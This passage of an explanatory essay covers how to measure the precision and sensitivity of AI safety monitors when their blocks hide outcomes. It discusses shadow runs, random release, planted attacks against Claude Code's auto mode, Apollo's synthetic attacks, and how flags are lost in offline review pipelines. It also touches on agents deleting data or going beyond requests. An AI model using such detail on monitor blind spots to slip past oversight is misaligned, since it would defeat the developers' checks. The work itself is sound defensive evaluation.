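Labels can also be wrong in a way that makes the monitor look more accurate, because reviewers who see its verdict may agree with it when they would otherwise have decided differently. Suppose that, in the worked example, reviewers who see the flags mark 120 of the 1,200 harmless flagged cases as harmful, and reviewers who see "cleared" overlook half of the 200 harmful cases that the monitor missed. Precision would appear to be 46% instead of 40%, and sensitivity 90% instead of 80%, even if reviewers read every case.

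Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this kind of influence with 410 annotators, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others worked without help. Those who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved significantly towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against the labels it had influenced, its measured performance rose significantly.

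Themes such as vaccine hesitancy are partly a matter of opinion, so people may defer to an AI more than they would on clear-cut questions. But *Bias in the Loop* (2025) also found some deference in an objective task, checking an AI's labels for tables of emissions data. Annotators with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of its mistakes. Many safety labels are more subjective than objective, such as whether "clean up old branches" authorised an agent to delete shared ones.

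Reviewers should work blind, without seeing the monitor's verdict, score or explanation, and flagged and cleared cases should arrive in one shuffled queue. A transcript that ends with a refused command still reveals the flag, so the evaluator can cut flagged transcripts just before the block and cleared ones at a comparable point. In cleared cases, this removes useful evidence about what happened next, so reviewers could judge the shortened version first and then judge the case again after reading the rest.

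An AI grader that never sees the monitor's verdict can still reach the same wrong verdict if the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company had more errors in common. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially related models.

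Using a better grader from another company may not avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. Most of this evidence comes from exam-style questions, so the overlap between a monitor's mistakes and its grader's could be quite different.

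The overlap matters a great deal in an audit of cleared cases, because the monitor missed every harmful case among them. Suppose a grader recognises all 800 harmful flagged cases but only 50 of the 200 misses. Its overall sensitivity is 85%. An audit with this grader would put the monitor's sensitivity at 94% when it is actually 80%, and a Rogan–Gladen correction using the 85% would barely change that estimate. The developer would need to know that the grader recognises only 25% of the harmful cleared cases, and people would have to read some cleared cases to find that out.

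### Judging what a blocked case would have done

A reviewer who labels a blocked case harmful is estimating Y(0), what would have happened without the intervention. Doctors have tried to estimate this systematically for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Many of these patients die after doctors withdraw life support because recovery looks unlikely, so nobody learns whether they would have woken up.

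In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 international experts to review 1,431 patients who had died after such a decision, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Groups of three or four experts saw a structured summary of each case with the original brain scans, and could ask questions. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued, choosing one of seven ranges from zero to more than 50%.

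In 47.9% of cases, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was at least 1%, a threshold that clinicians had identified as important in earlier research. Individual experts were fairly consistent, however. When they unknowingly reviewed 34 of the cases again at least a year later, the median difference from their first rating was zero steps on the scale.

The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts that these cases were different. The experts' typical estimate for these patients was the highest category, and no expert chose a category below 25–50%. This is good evidence that experts recognise clear recoveries, but it is little evidence that they can tell a 0.5% chance from a 5% one, which was the main source of disagreement. The experts also knew that the other patients had died, and had gained their experience in hospitals where doctors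 withdrew treatment from similar patients.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these judgements to evaluate prediction models. They scored each model separately on 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 without, comparing its predictions for the second group with the average expert estimate. Two models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.884, but for the other patients, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points and the second's by 5.

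However, the second model's probabilities were much less accurate for patients with known outcomes, with an average squared error of 0.407 compared with 0.116. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as informed opinion, not truth, so they present this as a trade-off and do not name a winner. Combining both groups into one score would have hidden the trade-off.

A safety team could adapt the method by asking several reviewers to estimate the probability that each case in a random sample of blocked cases would have ended in harm. The average of their answers estimates the monitor's precision. Probabilities are better than yes-or-no labels because if every blocked case had a 40% chance of harm, reviewers who had to choose would reasonably answer "no" each time, and precision would appear to be zero instead of 40%.

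The team could also copy the hidden test by showing reviewers some cases that went ahead, cut off where a block would have come, and comparing the reviewers' estimates with what happened. These cases should include both harmful and harmless ones, because Elmer and colleagues' test included only recoveries and so could not show whether experts were too optimistic. Even then, cases that went ahead may be easier to judge than those the monitor blocked. To observe what happens in flagged cases without intervention, a developer has to let some proceed, for example by releasing a small share at random.

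Expert review is also slow. Elmer and colleagues needed 1,032 hours of expert time, or about 40 minutes per case, so reviewing 200 blocked cases would take around 140 hours. Many blocked commands are simpler than a coma patient's records, but experts can be confidently wrong even about simple cases if they lack a fact about the outside world. For example, an engineer who didn't know about PocketOS's offsite backups would have been confidently wrong about its database.

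More reviewers would not have helped in that case, because they would all have lacked the same fact. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that one cannot tell from the recorded data alone whether experts agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

### Harm outside the log

Even if reviewers read every transcript perfectly, they would see only what the transcripts contain. A user may collect harmless-looking answers from several accounts, or from several companies' models, and combine them elsewhere. An agent may write code that passes its tests and fails a month later. In both cases the harm happens after the log ends, so even a careful reviewer would mark the session as harmless.

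Suppose that 50 of the worked example's 200 misses leave no trace in the text. If reviewers read all 98,000 cleared cases without making a mistake, they would find only 150 misses and overestimate sensitivity at 84%. Because this estimate has no sampling error, the developer could easily mistake it for the exact answer. Reviewers can also count harms that never happened, for example by labeling a conversation harmful when the user asked for dangerous instructions out of curiosity and never acted on them.

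Pinterest's audit largely avoids this problem because it measures only whether people saw content that breaks a written policy. That can be judged from the content itself, whatever the viewers did next. An audit of a misuse classifier largely avoids the problem too if it measures how many policy-breaking conversations the classifier missed. To measure how much harm the classifier missed, the developer needs information from elsewhere, such as later bug reports for an agent's code, fraud complaints or network records. These will be incomplete too, and matching them to individual sessions may be difficult or intrusive.

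## Observing flagged cases without intervening

Leaving flagged cases alone to see what happens is easiest before launch, when the monitor cannot block anything and nobody relies on it.

### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the monitor scores live traffic, but its flags trigger nothing. The developer logs each case's score and whether the monitor would have flagged it, then adds the outcome when it becomes known. Because nobody intervenes, the outcome logged for each flagged case is its untreated outcome, Y(0). In the worked example, 800 of the 2,000 flagged cases would end in harm, so the log gives the correct precision of 40% without any adjustment. The developer can also use the log to calculate precision at other thresholds, because the flags did not affect any outcomes.

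Estimating sensitivity still requires an audit to find the 200 harmful cases that the monitor cleared. A shadow run also provides no evidence about how well the intervention works, because the intervention never happens. And users who are never blocked have no reason to rephrase their requests or open new accounts.

Anthropic tested its newer misuse classifier, which is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by recording its flags without acting on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this shadow run on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic had reported in 2025 a figure of 0.38% for the first version of the classifiers.

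Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, which treats every flag as a false alarm. Whether this is reasonable depends on how rare harm is. If h is the share of cases that are harmful, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then:

flag rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

In the worked example, the flag rate is 2% but the false positive rate is only 1.2%, because 800 of the 2,000 flags are correct. The two rates are close only when harmful cases are much rarer than flags. If one query in 100,000 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 sought help with weapons, the false positive rate would be at least 0.049%. If one in 2,500 did and the classifier caught 90% of them, the false positive rate would be about 0.014%. The 0.05% is therefore close to an upper limit on the false positive rate, so Anthropic's description can overstate the false alarms but can't understate them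 by much.

The flag rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests a classifier misses, since one that caught all of them and one that caught none could both flag 0.05% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' evidence on misses comes from people who tried to defeat the system. Two intermediate designs in the paper flagged less traffic, 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

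The size of the improvement over the older system also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the paper gives a rate of 0.073% for a version of the older design that the team tested alongside the new ones. The drop from that rate is about a third.

### When an older monitor is already blocking

The outcomes in a shadow run are untreated only if nothing else intervenes. Suppose the current monitor in the worked example keeps blocking while a replacement runs in shadow and also flags 2,000 cases. The current monitor flags 1,500 of these too, including all 800 of its own correct flags. Of the 500 it clears, 100 are harmful. This means 900 of the replacement's 2,000 flags are correct, so its true precision is 45%. But the current monitor's interventions prevent 720 of those 900 harms, so the developer sees only 180 and measures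 precision as 9%.

The 500 cases that only the replacement flagged went ahead, so their 20% harm rate is reliable. The developer can use them to estimate what the replacement would add. The 1,500 cases that both monitors flagged provide little evidence about how well the replacement would catch the harm that the current monitor already catches.

*SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a language model agent that detects payment fraud, but it measures recall only on fraud that an earlier filter let through. All 16,140 transactions in the test, including 813 confirmed frauds, had already passed that filter. The researchers kept all of this fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments, which they note changes precision but not recall. The agent could do well on this test and still miss fraud that the filter was catching.

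With the most dangerous requests, developers can hardly avoid intervening in some way. Running a weapons classifier without acting on its flags is difficult to justify unless another safeguard is stopping dangerous replies, and that safeguard will affect the results.

### Releasing a random share of flags

Once a monitor is live, the developer can let a small random share of flagged cases proceed. Suppose the developer in the worked example releases 5% of them, or 100 cases, and about 40 end in harm. Each released case represents 20 flagged ones, so the estimated number of harmful flagged cases is 40 × 20, or 800, and the estimated precision is 40%. Intervention would have prevented 90% of the 40 harms, so releasing these cases results in about 36 extra harms.

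If p is a flagged case's chance of release, and Y is 1 for a released case that ends in harm and 0 for one that doesn't, then:

estimated precision = sum of (Y / p) / sum of (1 / p)

Both sums cover only the released cases. Feng and colleagues use the same weighting for hospital patients, but here the developer sets the probabilities instead of estimating them. Every flagged case must have some chance of release, which restores the overlap that automatic blocking removes.

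A larger release gives a better estimate but allows more harm:

| Share of flags released | Cases released | Extra harms | 95% interval for precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 20 | 7 | 22% to 61% |
| 5% | 100 | 36 | 31% to 50% |
| 10% | 200 | 72 | 33% to 47% |
| 20% | 400 | 144 | 35% to 45% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many released cases, and so about four times as much extra harm.

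The payments company Stripe has used random release to evaluate Radar, its fraud detection system. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, explains the method with invented figures. Suppose the model scores 100,000 of a million payments above its blocking threshold. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through at random and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds score below it. The model therefore flags 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%.

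Stripe can count the 10,000 misses because cardholders dispute charges they didn't make, although Manapat allows about 60 days for disputes to arrive. Nobody files a dispute when a misuse classifier clears a dangerous conversation, so to estimate sensitivity, an AI developer would usually have to combine random release with an audit of cleared cases.

Payment fraud also shows why precision is worth measuring even when a system rarely blocks legitimate payments. Stripe's *How we built it* states that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, about half of all blocks would be wrong even if Radar caught every fraudulent payment.

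The developer can also use one set of released cases to test many candidate monitors and thresholds, whereas a live comparison usually tests only two. Released cases improve training data too. Stripe's blocked payments produce no outcomes to learn from, so a new model trained without released cases would be biased towards the fraud that the old one misses, as Manapat warned in an earlier abstract with the same title. Insurers make a similar trade-off when they choose which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes it as a choice between using past knowledge to detect fraud and exploring for new types.

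### Choosing which flags to release

A developer can reduce the harm by releasing fewer of the cases that the monitor scores as most dangerous. Manapat recommends lowering the probability of release as the score rises, because a payment just above the threshold may or may not be fraud, while one with the maximum score almost certainly is. Manapat compares this to spending a budget. If the risk team agrees to let through $10,000 of fraud a month, Stripe should spend most of it on the payments it will learn the most from.

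Suppose the 600 highest-scoring flags in the worked example include 570 harmful cases, and the other 1,400 include 230. Releasing 5% of each group would let through about 40 harmful cases. Releasing 10 of the 600 and 95 of the 1,400 would let through about 25. The standard error would be about 3.3 percentage points in both cases.

Releasing fewer high-scoring cases reduces harm without losing much precision only if nearly all of those cases are harmful. Suppose instead that 60% of the top 1,000 flags and 20% of the bottom 1,000 are harmful. Releasing 10 from the top and 90 from the bottom, rather than 50 from each, would nearly double the standard error, from 4.5 points to 8. The developer could prevent more harm for the same loss of precision by releasing fewer than 50 cases from each group.

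Very small release probabilities also make the results unstable because they give the released cases large weights, which cause the same problem in an audit of cleared cases. Stripe's first chart of precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window jumped sharply whenever a heavily weighted payment entered or left the window.

The weighting also assumes that cases are independent, but they often aren't, because people retry. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times. If a developer releases each flagged attempt with a 5% chance, someone who makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Manapat's solution is to allow or block a whole payment session together. For an AI monitor, the equivalent would be to make one random choice per conversation, task or account.

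### Cases near the threshold

A more cautious developer could release only cases just above the threshold. Suppose 500 flagged cases in the worked example scored just above it, and 10% of them are harmful. Releasing 100 of these would cause about 9 extra harms instead of 36. The resulting estimate of 10% applies only to those 500 cases and would badly underestimate the monitor's overall precision of 40%, but it is the right figure for deciding whether to move the threshold. It is far above the 1.1% risk at which blocking became worthwhile in the earlier calculation, so the monitor should flag more cases.

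A bank near Manila did something similar with loans, using software that Karlan and Zinman helped it build (*Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, 2011). The software scored applicants from 0 to 100, rejected everyone below 31, and approved everyone above 59. It approved the rest at random, with a 60% chance for scores from 31 to 45 and an 85% chance for scores from 46 to 59. Loan officers didn't see the scores or know that some decisions were random. The study was mainly about how loans affected borrowers, but Karlan and Zinman point out that the random approvals also gave the bank data for revising its scoring model. The random range covered 1,601 of 2,158 applicants, so a developer who uses this method doesn't have to keep the range narrow. Because the bank rejected everyone below 31, it couldn't learn how those applicants would have repaid.

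An earlier experiment in South Africa shows how staff can undermine random release. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a lender whose managers thought branch staff were too strict. Loan officers first sorted rejected applicants into "egregiously uncreditworthy" and marginal. A computer then randomly selected some of the marginal applicants for approval, but the officers, who had a financial incentive to avoid risk, approved only 53% of those selected. The resulting loans appeared to be much less profitable than ordinary loans but still profitable, which gives some support to the managers' suspicion.

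The same reluctance among safety reviewers could bias an estimate of precision. If the developer selected 100 flagged cases for release and reviewers held back the 47 that looked worst, the other 53 might include only 10 harmful ones. Precision would then appear to be 19% instead of 40%. Reviewers who want to exclude dangerous cases should do so before the random draw, as the loan officers did with the egregious applicants.

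The German company Kreditech granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of applicants accepted in the usual way. In the rest of the data, Kreditech had accepted 39,579 applicants and rejected 18,047. If the unscored borrowers were typical of all applicants, the rejected applicants would have defaulted a little over three times as often as the accepted ones. The score was clearly distinguishing riskier applicants from safer ones, which the lender could not have established from accepted applicants alone.

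Lenders can avoid these losses by inferring how rejected applicants would have behaved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) finds that adding such inferences to the training data has only modest potential to improve a scoring model. Correcting the model's evaluation was more promising. The results suggest that lenders would raise profits by about 8% if they used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept.

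### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

A developer can also study an intervention's effect without releasing any flagged cases, by comparing cases just below the monitor's threshold with cases just above it. The two groups should be almost equally dangerous, but only the cases above the threshold trigger an intervention. A sudden drop in harm at the threshold is therefore evidence that the intervention prevents harm. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

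Suppose 50 of the 500 cases just below the threshold end in harm, compared with 5 of the 500 just above it. The intervention then appears to prevent about 90% of harm. This method requires that users cannot adjust their requests to score just below the threshold, and that someone checks both groups equally carefully. An attacker who can test requests repeatedly might well be able to make such adjustments.

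The result is useful for judging the intervention but a poor basis for estimating precision. With only 5 harms above the threshold, a 95% interval for the share prevented runs from about 75% to 96%. Estimating precision from the harms that still occur magnifies this uncertainty, so in the worked example precision could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. Even this range assumes the intervention works as well on the most dangerous cases as on those at the threshold.

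### Delays, warnings and sandboxes

Replacing a block with a milder intervention reveals more of what would have happened without intervention, while still offering some protection. Suppose the developer responds to 100 randomly chosen flagged cases with a warning that prevents half the harm. About 20 end in harm, 16 more than with the usual intervention. The developer can double the 20 to estimate that 40 were harmful, but only if there is good evidence that the warning prevents half the harm.

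A delay gives the user time to cancel a command or explain what it is for. In the earlier coding agent example, if the user confirmed that they wanted the shared branches deleted, the flag was probably a false alarm. A cancellation is harder to interpret, because the user may have realised that the command was dangerous or grown tired of waiting.

Running a flagged command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, provides more direct evidence. If the command deletes a database in the copy, it would probably have deleted the real one. But the copy may lack the real system's data, permissions or connections to other services, and an agent might act differently if it detects the sandbox. A sandbox copy of PocketOS's system could have shown the deletion without revealing that the hosting company had offsite backups. Sandboxes are less useful for conversations, because the harm depends on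 what a person does with the answer.

### Testing whether flags change outcomes at all

Before making any of these corrections, a developer might want to check whether the flags affect outcomes. If they don't, the ordinary log already records untreated outcomes. In a simple test proposed by Gower-Winter and Krempl, the developer assigns each case one of the two verdicts at random with equal probability, acts on that verdict, and then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would usually produce.

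With the usual 5% significance level, and harm rates of a and b in the two groups, they estimate the minimum number of cases in each group as:

n = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Across all traffic in the worked example, the harm rate is 1% without intervention and would be 0.1% with intervention in every case, so the test needs about 520 cases per group. Among flagged cases alone, the rates are 40% and 4%, and the test needs only about 10 cases per group. With these group sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, so a careful evaluator would use at least twice as many cases.

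Small effects are much harder to detect. If the intervention were a warning that reduced harm from 40% to 38%, each group would need about 4,600 flagged cases, more than twice as many as the example contains. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for situations where there are too few cases to tell whether the flags have an effect. Failing to detect an effect in such a region is not evidence that the flags have none.

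The test also assumes that the effect is the same for every kind of case. If blocks averted harm for some users and caused an equal amount for others, blocked and unblocked cases would have similar outcomes on average. A positive result shows only that interventions affect outcomes, so a monitor that flagged cases at random could pass if its interventions were effective.

### The Baxstrom patients

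Perhaps the most striking release of flagged cases followed a court ruling. New York kept a prisoner, Johnnie Baxstrom, in a secure hospital after his sentence ended in 1961 because psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for a civil one. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection of the law. New York then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to civil hospitals.

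Until the transfers, nobody could test the psychiatrists' predictions. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* argues that false positives usually stay hidden because there is little opportunity to observe them. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973) found that only 20% of the patients had any record of assault in the first four years after the transfers. Of 121 patients in the study's sample who lived in the community at some point, police arrested 21 and courts convicted 9.

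If we treat the psychiatrists' flag as a prediction that a patient would assault someone within four years, its precision was about 20%. This figure may still partly reflect intervention. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that about half of the patients were still in civil hospitals four years later, where staff may have prevented some violence. The patients were also middle-aged on average and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, so some may have been more dangerous when psychiatrists first assessed them.

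Predictions with low precision can still have some value. Steadman compared the Baxstrom patients with 359 others whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer during the previous two years. Of the approved patients, 6% had a record of assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients. But the approved patients were about ten years older at transfer, which could explain much of the difference.

A later New York study provided a fairer comparison by following criminal defendants whom psychiatrists had assessed as either dangerous or not dangerous. Among those who returned to the community, police arrested 13 of the 96 "dangerous" defendants (14%) and 11 of the 70 others (16%) for a violent crime. By this measure, the predictions were no better than chance. An evaluator who looked only at the flagged group would have seen 14% precision but could not have known that the unflagged group was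 arrested at a similar rate.

Flagged and cleared cases also need to be followed for similar lengths of time. In a Massachusetts study, about 35% of 49 patients whom staff considered dangerous committed a violent offence after release, compared with 8% of those whom staff had recommended for release. Steadman points out that some patients in the first group had been free for over a year longer than some in the second, which gave them more time to offend. A developer would have the same problem if it followed the flagged cases it released for three months but cleared cases for only one month.

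### Is it acceptable to withhold protection?

The Baxstrom patients benefited from the release because detention seriously harmed anyone who wasn't dangerous. Blocks and bans also harm innocent people, though usually far less. When the developer in the worked example releases 100 flagged cases, about 60 involve people the monitor would have wrongly stopped. Defenders of random release can also argue that a developer who never tests a monitor may leave many more people unprotected. If the results helped the developer raise the monitor's sensitivity from 80% to 84%, the improvement would offset the 36 extra harms over the next 100,000 cases.

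Ansari and colleagues, writing about hospitals, raise the main objection that withholding a model's predictions from random patients amounts to a perpetual or recurring clinical trial. Once doctors rely on the model and its use becomes standard care, patients without it may be at greater risk or receive fewer resources. A short trial before the model becomes standard is easier to defend than a perpetual one.

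Who bears the harm also matters. A lender that accepts risky applicants mostly loses its own money, and Stripe can budget for the fraud it deliberately allows. When a misuse classifier lets through a request for help with a scam, the victim never agreed to take part in the experiment and may never learn of it. Consent from the user who made the request would not solve this. A developer could compensate some victims for lost money, but not for serious injury.

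This balance between possible losses and what the developer learns changes completely when a single case could be catastrophic. Suppose that each month's 2,000 flags included one request that would lead to mass deaths if the model answered it. Releasing a random 5% of flagged requests would give a 5% chance of disaster in the first month and a 46% chance over a year. The developer would also learn very little from months without a disaster, because the sample would usually miss such a rare case. Random release is therefore unacceptable for a classifier that guards against biological weapons, even if almost all of its flags are false alarms.

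The developer can restrict the random draw to flagged cases whose worst plausible outcome, if released, is limited and reversible, such as commands that affect files with a tested backup. The estimate then applies only to those cases. If the developer in the worked example excluded the 200 most dangerous flagged cases, 190 of them harmful, precision among the remaining 1,800 would be 34%, compared with 40% among all 2,000. The developer would also have no observed outcomes for the excluded cases.

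## Testing with planted cases whose truth is known

When flagged cases are too dangerous to release, an evaluator can test the monitor on imitations that hurt nobody if the monitor clears them. A planted case might be an invented request for forbidden instructions, or a destructive command that the monitor sees but that never runs. The evaluator labels each case as harmful before the monitor judges it, and so knows the correct verdict even when the monitor blocks the case. The evaluator can then find every miss by checking the monitor's verdict on each planted case.

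Planting cases also solves the problem of harm being rare. If the evaluator in the worked example plants 200 harmful cases and the monitor flags 160, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. In a random audit of cleared traffic, reviewers would have to read 10,000 cases to get a slightly wider interval of 73% to 87%.

An evaluator cannot measure precision with planted cases, because precision depends on how common harm is in real traffic. If the evaluator forgot to remove the 200 planted cases from the log, they would raise the measured precision from 40% to 44%, because 960 of 2,160 flags would be correct.

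The evaluator can combine planted cases with a review of real flags to estimate how many harmful cases the monitor missed. If the monitor catches 80% of planted cases and reviewers find 800 correct flags among the real ones, there should be about 800 / 0.8, or 1,000, real harmful cases, including 200 misses that nobody has read. This works only if the monitor catches planted and real harms at the same rate. If it catches 80% of real harms but 95% of planted ones because they are easier, the same calculation gives 842 harmful cases and only 42 misses.

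### Dangerous commands in front of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared Claude Code's auto mode with people who approve each command by hand. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

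The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

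These testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having them check those commands would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

The table also shows how human reports can mislead an evaluator who uses them as a second source for finding misses. Auto mode caught 137 of the 143 commands that the testers blocked, so an evaluator who knew only about those commands would estimate its sensitivity at 96%. The true figure is 89%. The estimate is too high because the testers and auto mode tended to overlook the same commands. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed. With real traffic, nobody would have had the full list of 1,053 commands needed to detect the error.

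Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The 13.6% average therefore depends on when the vendor inserted the commands. Anthropic attributes the drop to approval becoming a habit. Its usage data fit this explanation, since users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

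The artificial setting may have made the testers careless, because they had no code of their own to lose, or more cautious than usual, because they knew they were being evaluated. For the comparison to reverse, people working on their own projects would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. That seems unlikely for someone clicking through routine prompts, though perhaps less so for an engineer about to change a live database. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems.

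How well the 89% applies to real use is less clear. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about ambiguous ones, such as deleting shared branches after a vague request to clean up. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor reused 20 commands across all the sessions, the experiment was closer to 20 separate tests than 1,053. Because the results cover only dangerous commands, a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured false alarms separately, on its employees' ordinary tool calls.

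### Attacks inserted into real coding sessions

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, made the surroundings more realistic by inserting synthetic attacks into trajectories from real coding work. It used three datasets, which covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Anthropic received a set of successful attacks and Apollo's recommendations, then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

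Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, because Anthropic could have fixed only the examples it had seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks in this set that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This may slightly overstate the improvement, since the combined figure includes the attacks that Anthropic worked from. If the held-out set also started at 12%, the new version would have missed about 8 of every 100 attacks in that set, including about 2 that the old version would have stopped. That is still a clear improvement, and it suggests that most of the gain carried over to new attacks.

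Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and they were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted. The 7% could be too high, because ordinary mistakes aren't designed to get past a classifier. It could also be too low, because an openly malicious action may be easier to recognise than a well-meant one that goes slightly beyond what the user asked for. The pilot is better evidence of the improvement, because both versions were tested on the same attacks.

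Another test shows why an evaluator should score the monitor's verdicts separately from the final outcome. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran agents ten times through each of 72 scenarios in which hostile instructions appeared in material the agent was reading. With auto mode on, none of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models. But without auto mode or any other added safeguard, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Because the agents resisted almost every attack without auto mode, the absence of successful attacks with it on provides very little evidence about its sensitivity.

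### Following a planted case to the end

In offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions after they have happened, a monitor flags a transcript, automatic filters may discard the flag, and a person may look at what remains. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that outsiders cannot judge how effective these systems are from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a person after the later filters. OpenAI compares its monitoring with employee reports, which reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

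GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand in for, since otherwise the figures for review and escalation mean little.

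The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose that a monitor flags 90% of planted attacks, the filters keep 70% of the flagged ones, and reviewers escalate 80% of those they receive. The sensitivity of the whole pipeline is then:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504

Of 1,000 attacks, the monitor flags 900, the filters send 630 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 504. A developer who reported only the monitor's 90% would greatly overstate how many attacks get a response, which is about 50%. The developer might also work on the wrong part. A perfect monitor would raise the response rate only to 56%, while filters that kept 90% of the flagged attacks would raise it to 65%.

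This multiplication is valid only if the developer measures each rate on the cases that survived the previous stage. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that testing all safeguards together is often impractical and describes testing the components separately, then combining the results. If a developer tested the monitor, filters and reviewers on separate but similar sets of attacks and got 90%, 70% and 80%, the true overall rate could be from 40% to 70%. It would be 70% if the filters discarded every attack that the monitor or the reviewers would miss. It would be 40% if each stage missed different attacks, because the losses of 10%, 30% and 20% would then add up to 60%. Sending even 100 planted cases through the whole pipeline would help. If reviewers escalated 50 of them, the 95% interval would run from about 40% to 60%.

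The filtering and human review that follow a flag can matter more than the monitor. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. If 200 of those flags were real attacks, reviewers could see at most a quarter of them, even with perfect filters. Real attacks are probably much rarer than that. If so, catching them depends on whether the filters can pick out a handful from 100,000 flags, which a test of the monitor alone cannot measure.

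Planted cases also take up reviewers' time. If ten of the 50 transcripts they review each week were planted, those cases would fill a fifth of the queue. To measure how reviewers normally behave, the developer has to hide from them which cases are planted. Someone else has to be able to identify those cases before an escalation leads to a real response, such as closing an account.

Time to detection matters because an attack can count towards the 50% even if reviewers escalate it a week after the damage is done. A developer could set a deadline and report, for example, the share of planted attacks that reviewers escalate within an hour.

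*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside assessors with access to a company could examine its review queues and past flags to check whether the right people saw them in time. But companies change their monitoring continuously, so the findings may soon be out of date. Such work can also be expensive. When two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, they spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

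### Do planted cases resemble real ones?

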